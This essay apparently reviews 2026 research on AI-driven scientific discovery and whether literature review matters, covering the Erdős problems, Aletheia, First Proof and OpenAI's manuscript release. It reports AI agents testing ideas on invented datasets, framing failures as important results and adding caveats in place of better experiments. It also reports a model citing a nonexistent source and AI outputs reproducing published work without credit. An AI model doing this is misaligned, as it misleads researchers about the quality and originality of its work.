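| Burgers' equation (a model of fluid flow) | 0.42% |
| Stability of mRNA vaccines | 0.39% |

The largest number is misleading because most of that gain came from fixing invalid answers. The original circle-packing program worked for 26 circles, but the test used between 26 and 32, and the program often produced invalid answers for the other numbers. The Parkinson's program improved partly by doing more work, since it took 22 minutes to run instead of just over one.

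Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain on Burgers' equation to the starting program, which came from very recent research. For the vaccine task, they point to a 30-minute limit on running time. The first explanation matters for OpenAI's premise because a discovery has to go beyond what the field already knows. Someone who starts with an ordinary competition entry can improve it by finding better published methods, but this is catching up with the field. On Burgers' equation, where DeepEvolve started closest to the limit of existing knowledge, it gained less than half a percent.

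Liu and colleagues also had a language model, o3-mini, rate the originality of the old and new algorithms, and it rated the new ones higher. But o3-mini had written DeepEvolve's proposals, so it was rating its own ideas.

### Theories from papers and theories from memory

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) compares reading with parametric knowledge more directly. Given a request for a theory on some topic in AI, its system, Theorizer, finds up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results from each and asks a language model to propose general laws that fit them. A law might state that a certain change improves machine translation. For comparison, the model also proposed laws on the same topic from parametric knowledge alone.

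The researchers gave Theorizer 100 requests and asked for two kinds of theory, one meant to be accurate and one meant to be novel. Theorizer could read papers up to June 2025. To test the laws in these theories, a language model derived about five predictions from each law, then searched papers from July to December 2025 for results that supported or contradicted them.

| Aim and source of the laws | Laws that later papers tested | Average support for their predictions |
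|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accurate, from papers | 51% | 90% |
| Novel, from memory | 4% | 34% |
| Novel, from papers | 16% | 61% |

When the aim was accuracy, reading up to 100 papers barely changed how often the evidence supported the predictions, because the model could already make safe claims about its field without them. Reading made a large difference when the aim was novelty, which is what matters for discovery. However, the figure for novel laws produced from memory is uncertain because later papers tested only 34 of them.

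This is fairly good evidence for the practical interpretation of OpenAI's premise, that systems without access to the literature waste effort on ideas that fail. But GPT-4.1, the model that wrote Theorizer's laws, reportedly had no training data from after June 2024, so the papers also gave it up to a year of more recent results. The papers may have helped mainly because they were recent, in which case retraining the model would have worked too. Testing a version of Theorizer that could read only papers from before June 2024 would show how much close reading adds.

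The laws from papers were also less novel than those from memory. Jansen and colleagues used language models to judge samples of 100 laws for seven kinds of novelty, such as reporting a new effect or giving a new explanation. The laws from memory did better on all seven, whichever aim the model was given. Among the laws meant to be accurate, for example, 69% of those from memory described a new effect, compared with 36% of those from papers.

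Reading may have made the model less original, but the comparison is biased. The judges checked each law only against the 70 or so papers that Theorizer had found for that topic. A law derived from those papers will naturally overlap with them, while a law from memory could repeat some other paper without the judges noticing. A false law can also look novel because nobody has found evidence for it.

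If we multiply the two figures for each kind of novel law, we find that those from papers were about seven times as likely as those from memory to gain support from later research. But they also cost almost seven times as much to produce, so for the same money the model could have written about as many successful novel laws from memory.

When the model repeatedly answered the same request from memory, it soon produced almost nothing but duplicates, while reading papers gave it more variety. Relying on memory would also mean testing far more false laws to find the true ones, which would be very expensive if each law needed an experiment.

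### Papers that narrow the search

Giving a model literature doesn't always make its ideas more varied. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compares five ways of retrieving papers, using four models on 15 topics. With all five, a model's ideas from the same set of papers were more alike than its ideas without papers. When the researchers combined ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods gave 10% to 18% more variety than using no literature, and the fifth made almost no difference. Average quality and novelty changed little.

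This is roughly what we would expect if a model's ideas stay close to what it has just read. Someone who wants varied ideas could therefore give different papers to different copies of a model, instead of having every copy read the same review, though the variety is only useful if some of the additional ideas are good.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares human researchers with agents that each started from a few papers and could search for more. The agents' ideas stayed closer to the starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. The gap appeared in all 12 fields studied. Many good papers make a small improvement to an earlier one, so staying close isn't necessarily a fault. Every agent could search the literature, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of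 reading from the models' own tendencies.

Which papers a system reads probably matters more. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), another test of idea generation, papers from other fields led to more novel proposals than papers from the same field. *IdeaScientist* also measured how far each proposal differed from the obvious solutions, which a model had worked out from closely related work. Papers from other fields raised this score only slightly, from 33.5% to 35.7%. The benefit of reading outside the field fits Darwin's use of pigeon breeding and Malthus.

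*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which describes a group of agents that develop research proposals, includes the ablation that DeepEvolve lacked. The full system summarises insights from papers and gives them to agents that debate what to propose. In the version without retrieval, a model writes insights of the same length and format from its own knowledge, so the two versions differ only in whether the insights come from papers.

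On a scale where the full system scores 50, the version without retrieval averaged 49.5. Its ideas were less novel and significant but slightly clearer and more feasible. Removing the debate lowered the average to 33.0, so debate contributed much more to this system's scores than retrieval did.

The near tie may overstate the quality of the proposals from the version without reading. Those proposals cited an average of 1.9 works, typically from 2021, while the full system's cited 3.6, typically from 2026. According to *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the judge favoured the older ideas partly because they were familiar. A proposal that ignores five years of research might look good even if another team has already done the work.

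These studies all evaluate written ideas rather than finished results. In mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the finished result, agents with a library of earlier papers did no better than agents without one in either OEIS Open or OpenFrontiers. Reading may therefore help more with choosing what to work on than with solving a problem someone else has chosen. Theorizer's novel laws also suggest this.

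### Two rejected papers

A system can choose a promising idea and still do poor research on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments, and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

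The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality scored highest, at 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 for the other. The authors were more critical of the choice of data and experiments, and of conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents understood the questions and proposed sensible directions, much like those the human researchers had taken. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or selected by hand, and presented the failures as important negative results. Within ten hours, both had given up their most ambitious aims. They finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

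A defender of OpenAI's premise could blame poor use of the literature. Kirgis and colleagues report that the final papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work, and the reviewers thought the papers poorly justified what they added to comparable research. Reading is also one way to learn how much evidence a good paper needs, which Boote and Beile would count as part of understanding a field.

But the agents had access to that information and didn't act on it. They could search the whole web, and their instructions told them to get feedback from AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, those reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of running better experiments. This suggests they lacked the judgement to recognise when their evidence was too weak and the persistence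 to start again, and another literature review wouldn't have given them either.

Qiushi Engine had a similar weakness on the hard set. It most often missed repeated runs and statistical tests, which were incomplete in 16 of the 40 tasks. The instructions had explicitly asked for them, so the system didn't need to learn from the literature that they were necessary.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors who graded them knew an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent framework, had nearly all the same problems, so the problems weren't limited to one model. More recent models might do better.

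The same method could measure how much reading the literature contributes. Researchers could run several agents on each unpublished question and give half of them a thorough literature review that the original authors wrote without revealing their results. If those agents wrote clearly better papers, poor reviewing would have been limiting the others. If the agents given the review still gave up their most ambitious aims within hours and tested their ideas on a handful of invented examples, poor reviewing would be an unlikely explanation for those failures.

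## Telling a new result from a known one

A system can prove a theorem without reading any papers, but the proof won't show whether someone else proved it first. A proof checker doesn't help, because it accepts old proofs as readily as new ones. So even if reading contributes little to finding a result, a defender of OpenAI's premise can argue that people need the literature to recognise a discovery once a system has made it.

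### Ten problems that were already solved

Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, describes how the best-known mistake of this kind began. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Number 339 looked too easy to still be open, so he gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, then asked GPT-5 about every problem the site listed as open, and it located published solutions to ten in all.

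Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, The Decoder reports. GPT-5 had found papers containing solutions he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

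"Found solutions" can mean locating existing solutions or working out new ones, and people who already expected GPT-5 to make discoveries read it the second way. Even if all ten solutions were correct, the announcement would still have been wrong, because it presented known results as new.

The search itself was impressive, though. Bubeck and colleagues explain that Erdős raised problem 339 in a 100-page paper with Ronald Graham, which contains many other problems and has about 700 citations. A person would have had to go through those citations to find the relevant one. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question, and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated the German proofs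 so that the mathematicians could check them.

The Decoder also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches, not to solve the hardest problems. AI systems have solved open problems since then, including the two that GPT-6 Astra solved in *FrontierMath Erdős*, but Tao's description fits the first few months well. According to Howlett, AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved by February 2026, mostly by searching the literature.

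### Seven hundred problems and five new answers

In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind tried to solve the problems on Bloom's list instead of looking them up. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team gave Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, all 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, narrowed the responses to 212 that might be correct. Human mathematicians couldn't give a clear verdict on 12 of these, found fundamental flaws in 137, and judged 63 technically correct.

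Fifty of the 63 were worthless, because they answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, and more often Aletheia had misunderstood a technical term. The remaining 13 fall into four groups:

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Gave what seems to be the first correct solution | 2 |
| Gave what seems to be the first correct solution to one part | 3 |
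| Worked out a solution that people later found in the literature | 3 |
| Located a published solution | 5 |

The headline figures of five new solutions and eight known ones therefore mix two activities. Aletheia worked out eight solutions for itself, and three of them were already known. (Some later accounts give a slightly lower count of new results. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits Aletheia with solving four open problems in this study.)

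Feng and colleagues expected checking the proofs to be the hard part, but the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five because the team and outside experts found earlier work rather than mistakes in the proofs. Feng and colleagues describe their final classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

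Two months earlier, Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 about every open problem on Bloom's site. Its search apparently missed the solutions that Aletheia and the human experts found later, unless Bloom added those problems in the meantime. One of those solutions, to problem 1089, is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they had resolved an Erdős problem.

The three-eighths share of already known results comes from Erdős problems and can't be assumed to hold for everything AI systems prove. Feng and colleagues point out that human mathematicians rarely duplicate published work in this way. They think it happens so often with AI and Erdős problems because the solutions are too simple to attract attention when people find them. None of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and Feng and colleagues consider it highly plausible that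 people had already found these too but didn't think them important enough to publish.

Confirming that a result is new takes less searching when the problem is famous. In May 2026, as Liu describes, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Specialists had studied that conjecture for decades and would have heard if somebody had settled it. Nine mathematicians checked the argument, but there was little need to check whether the conjecture was still open. Novelty is hardest to check for minor results, which are also the results AI systems can produce in the largest numbers.

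### Proofs that a model may have remembered

Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the three solutions that turned out to be known, and found no sign that it had copied them from a paper during the task. But the model could have absorbed the solutions in training, directly or through an intermediate source, and the logs wouldn't show it. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting anyone.

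Problem 397 illustrates the danger. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof-writing system Aristotle, later found the same one independently. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models train on many olympiad problems, so the two systems may have arrived at the same counterexample through mathematical skill or because both had seen the same solution.

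Bubeck and colleagues include a more detailed case from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs, as a function of a size *n*. GPT-5 first gave them several wrong arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that didn't exist. Then it gave an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan were very excited when they found a construction that needs exactly that many, which completed the answer.

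They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to his. The two people had also repeated known work, since Alon's paper proves the other half of the result, though in a different way.

When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper. So the model could find the source, but didn't when asked to produce a proof. One conversation is little evidence, but it suggests the easy precaution of giving the finished result back to a model and asking only who has proved it before.

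A literature search can show that a result isn't new by finding it in print. But it can't establish where a model got the result, because a model that has read a proof might still have worked it out independently. A search also can't find unpublished ideas. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, with formal proofs of all ten, and Liu reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their unpublished work.

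### What the Erdős record counts

Tao started a public wiki to keep track of what AI systems had contributed to the Erdős problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey that Tao co-wrote, counted its entries as they stood on 30 June 2026. Four of the categories concern the relation between a result and earlier work:

| Category | Unique problems | Listed records |
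|---|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable literature identified | 57 | 61 |
| AI alone, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 | 84 |

The second column counts rows in the wiki's tables. One problem can have several rows, so the first column counts each problem once per category. A problem may appear in more than one category, so adding up the first column would count some problems twice. "AI alone" means the wiki's editors considered the human contribution not significant.

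Jiang and colleagues warn against reading the first row as 57 successes. Nobody recorded how many problems people tried without success, so the success rate is unknown. Inclusion is selective, and the entries mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. An entry can also change category when somebody finds earlier work.

The first row contains results for which nobody has yet identified comparable literature. As people keep looking, results can move from the first row to the second, but not back. Of the 86 records in the two rows, 25 (29%) have comparable literature that people found only after the AI system had finished. This gives a rough idea of how often an apparently new answer to an obscure problem wasn't new, though "comparable" work needn't contain the same result.

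### The search for a solution to problem 728

Problem 728 is the most carefully documented entry from the early months. The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Erdős and three colleagues asked how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! exactly. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the answer that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced in January 2026. For any chosen multiple of log *n*, infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n* give a gap of about that size, even when *a* and *b* stay well away from 0 and *n*.

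The first attempt didn't count as a full solution, because the problem's wording on the website was vague and the proof covered only one interpretation. Participants in the site's forum agreed on what Erdős had probably meant. Kevin Barreto, who was operating GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could cover that version too. Two days after the first announcement, Aristotle had a formal proof.

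A forum participant called KoishiChan then looked for earlier solutions. KoishiChan had often found them for other problems that AI systems had supposedly solved, but this time found none. Sothanaphan calls 728 the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI alone, but adds that it is impossible to rule out an earlier solution.

A simple calculation shows how much a failed search is worth. Suppose the chance that a solution is already in print is *p*, and that a search would find such a solution with probability *r*, its recall. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a solution is in print falls to

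*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

If *p* is 30%, roughly the share in the Erdős record, a search with 80% recall that finds nothing leaves about an 8% chance that the result is already known. Codex reached that recall on the Spanish plume once it had a library login. With the 41% it managed without the login, the chance is still 20%. It reaches zero only if recall is perfect. KoishiChan's record suggests high recall, which is why that particular failure to find anything was informative.

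More searches help, but less than applying the formula repeatedly would suggest, because a paper that one searcher can't find is probably hard for the next to find too. Bubeck and colleagues report that Bloom, Tao and others began posting failed AI searches to the Erdős site, and describe these as a "soft certificate" that the literature is unlikely to contain a solution. If all the searches use similar models and the same open-access papers, ten failed searches may be little stronger evidence than one.

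Problem 728 also shows that novelty comes in degrees. The AI proof uses the same strategy as a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance on which numbers divide the middle binomial coefficients. When forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied that he should be able to get a similar result by modifying his own argument and adding one lemma, which was identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote this up. The answer was new, because nobody had published it before January 2026. But an expert who had thought to ask the question could have answered it fairly quickly, and a check that returns only "new" or "not new" would not show this.

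### Automatic novelty checks

Developers have tried to automate the check for whether an idea is new since at least 2024. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, generates research ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers. It uses a language model to search for each idea in Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, and discards the idea if the model finds something too similar (Lu et al., 2024).

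Beel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, tested the system independently and found that the filter relied on simple keyword searches and often classified established ideas as new. One was micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on a few examples at a time. Keyword searches fail in cases like this, where the system describes an old idea in its own words.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed substantially from one, and the original authors confirmed these cases. Automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate because the documents copied ideas rather than sentences.

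The true share could be higher than 24%, since experts can flag only the sources they know or can find. Reviewers who aren't looking for plagiarism would presumably notice less. The systems that wrote the documents are now old, and GPT-5's success with the Erdős problems suggests that newer models would be better at searching by meaning. But prior work is easier to recognize for the Erdős problems than for most research ideas, because a theorem has an exact statement and a searcher knows what would count as the same result. It is much less clear when two methods for training a language model are the same idea.

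### Credit for earlier work in First Proof

First Proof, which eleven mathematicians launched in February 2026, tries to avoid the problem by choosing questions whose answers nobody has published. The organisers took ten problems from their own research, kept their proofs private and tested the questions on language models to check that no answers were in the training data.

Even so, Howlett reports that a partial solution to one problem soon turned up online. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, had contributed the problem, and the partial proof was on an old version of his own website, preserved by the Internet Archive. If a leading mathematician can overlook his own earlier work, it's hard to expect anyone to certify that nobody else has ever proved a result.

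In the second batch, referees graded the answers much as a journal would. According to Harvard FAS, they gave the same grade, minor revisions, to some answers for mathematical errors and to others for inadequate citations.

Jiang and colleagues describe how thirty experts judged the third batch, whose results came out on 14 October 2026. The experts read anonymised submissions from five systems and gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which means crediting earlier work. Separate scores make it clear when a correct proof is missing a citation or a proof with many references is wrong.

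ProofCouncil, a system that combines several AI agents, solved nine of the ten problems by the organisers' standard, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The other three systems solved four, three and none. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four problems, so the separate scores measure different things. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that the three best systems had web search switched on. They could therefore look up the work they were supposed to credit, so failing to credit it is harder to excuse.

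First Proof can test whether a system is honest about what it used, but not whether it can tell that a result is new, because the contributors already had proofs of all ten results. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer, because reading a wrong proof takes up an expert's time. A system called Siege submitted nothing for five problems. The organisers of a future test could apply similar scoring to novelty by including some questions with obscure published answers and subtracting marks when a system claims one of those answers as its own discovery.

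### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Telling new results from known ones can be a large task. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Jiang and colleagues explain that the company posed about 4,000 problems, selected from the outputs and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are fewer discoveries than manuscripts. For most results, the model used an average of three hours of computation.

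Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen. The withdrawn manuscripts, on related questions in algebraic geometry, all depended on a construction that a sign error invalidated. Liu's group also ran its proof-checking agent, OSVerify, on eleven of OpenAI's preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held once the proofs were revised.

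Those three withdrawals were due to errors rather than the discovery of earlier work, but that is weak evidence that the results are new. A reader or a program can find errors quickly because they are in the manuscript itself. Finding earlier work requires searching the literature, which was part of the longest step in Feng and colleagues' study, even though they had at most 63 correct solutions to examine. For OpenAI's release, specialists would have to do the same for 372 families across many areas of mathematics. If 5% of the families repeated known results, specialists would have to check all 372 to identify the 19 or so that did.

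The claimed results probably include fewer duplicates than the Erdős problems did, because many of them concern famous questions, and mathematicians would know if somebody had already answered those. The lesser results are more likely to repeat earlier work that nobody has noticed. It is also unclear who is responsible for finding that work, because OpenAI credited the manuscripts to itself and named no human authors. Feng and colleagues argue that people should write every mathematics paper, even when an AI system has supplied all the mathematics, because only people can be held accountable for giving credit correctly.

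### Who has to do the checking

None of these episodes shows that a system must review literature to make a discovery. Whether a result is new doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked. Learning that some of the yeast robot Adam's hypotheses already had strong published evidence didn't make the others any newer. Whoever announces a result needs the literature to know that it is a discovery, but that may not be the system that found it.

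People can check whether a result is new, as they did in nearly every case above. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system's developers asked three outside experts for an independent opinion on its solution to a problem that one of the developers had submitted. The experts judged the results new and the argument likely correct. This works well for one proof but badly for hundreds. If systems produce results faster than specialists can compare them with earlier work, there will be more and more results that nobody can confidently call discoveries.

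A separate tool could do part of the work of checking whether a result is new. Liu describes Matlas, a search engine that takes a query and finds the mathematical statements closest to it in meaning, from a collection of 8.5 million drawn from 435,000 papers and more than 1,900 textbooks. Jiang and colleagues mention PriorProof, which tests whether the techniques in a proof already occur in a dated collection of formal proofs. They caution that a technique missing from the collection isn't necessarily new, particularly as mathematicians have formalised only a small part of their literature.

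Such a tool can also make the opposite mistake and reject a new result because it resembles a known one. This is hard to avoid when a result combines published findings, as in the dispute over whether Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA was original. Nobody may ever discover this mistake, whereas somebody usually corrects a false claim of novelty.

If a separate tool can check whether a result is new, the system that makes the discovery doesn't need that skill. For example, a company could connect an excellent theorem prover that can't review literature to a search engine that can find earlier results. The pair would still need the literature, so OpenAI's premise would hold for the whole process but not for the prover. A poor score on the literature-review test would then be a reason to add a search tool rather than to doubt the prover.

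The check also requires less than literature synthesis. To learn whether problem 1089 has already been solved, someone needs to find one remark from 1981 and recognise that it answers the question. They don't need to compare studies, weigh their quality or state what they jointly support. The search needs high recall, whereas OpenAI's deep research agent was designed to write reports. Recognising a match can take careful reading. For problem 515, mathematicians had to confirm that an old paper's definition of a function was broad enough. But a system could do all this well and still be bad at writing literature reviews.

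Judging *how much* of a result is new requires more than checking whether it is already known. To see that the proof for problem 728 was a short step from Pomerance's, someone had to understand both arguments and compare them, which is much closer to what a good reviewer does. Deciding whether a result matters requires similar understanding. A system could leave that decision to people too, but then it would depend on them to identify which of its results were worth pursuing.

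Checking the literature early saves a system from working on questions with published answers, but a system that finds the standard approach first may never try another. As a compromise, the developers of Rethlas, a proof-writing agent that Liu helped to extend, block literature search in odd-numbered rounds of work and allow it in even-numbered ones, so the agent has to try its own approach before it sees other people's.
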